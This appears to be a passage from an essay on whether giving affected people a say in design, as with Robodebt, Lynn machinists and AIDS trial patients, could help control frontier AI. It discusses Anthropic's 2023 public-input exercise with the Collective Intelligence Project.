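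Giving a say to the people excluded from the design might have prevented Robodebt, since a welfare organisation could have explained in one meeting that people often start or lose a job halfway through the year. It also worked for a time at Lynn, where machinists helped correct the programs. In both cases, these people knew things that the operators needed, so including them would have improved control as well as spreading power.

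The method is less promising against a misaligned frontier model. People who use a chatbot can report that it is rude or wrong, but they cannot tell from a conversation how it would behave with access to a weapons system. Users also have less leverage than the patients had. A trial needs people who take the pills and report honestly, whereas an AI developer loses little if one user leaves. Its researchers, its largest customers and the towns where it wants to build data centres have more leverage, at least while it still needs them.

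In 2023 Anthropic tried a mild version of this with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. They asked about 1,000 Americans which principles a chatbot should follow, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the answers. It later added one of the principles, on respecting the rights of disabled people, to the guidelines for Claude 3. But Anthropic decided whether to hold the exercise and which results to use, whereas the AIDS patients could disrupt a trial that ignored them.
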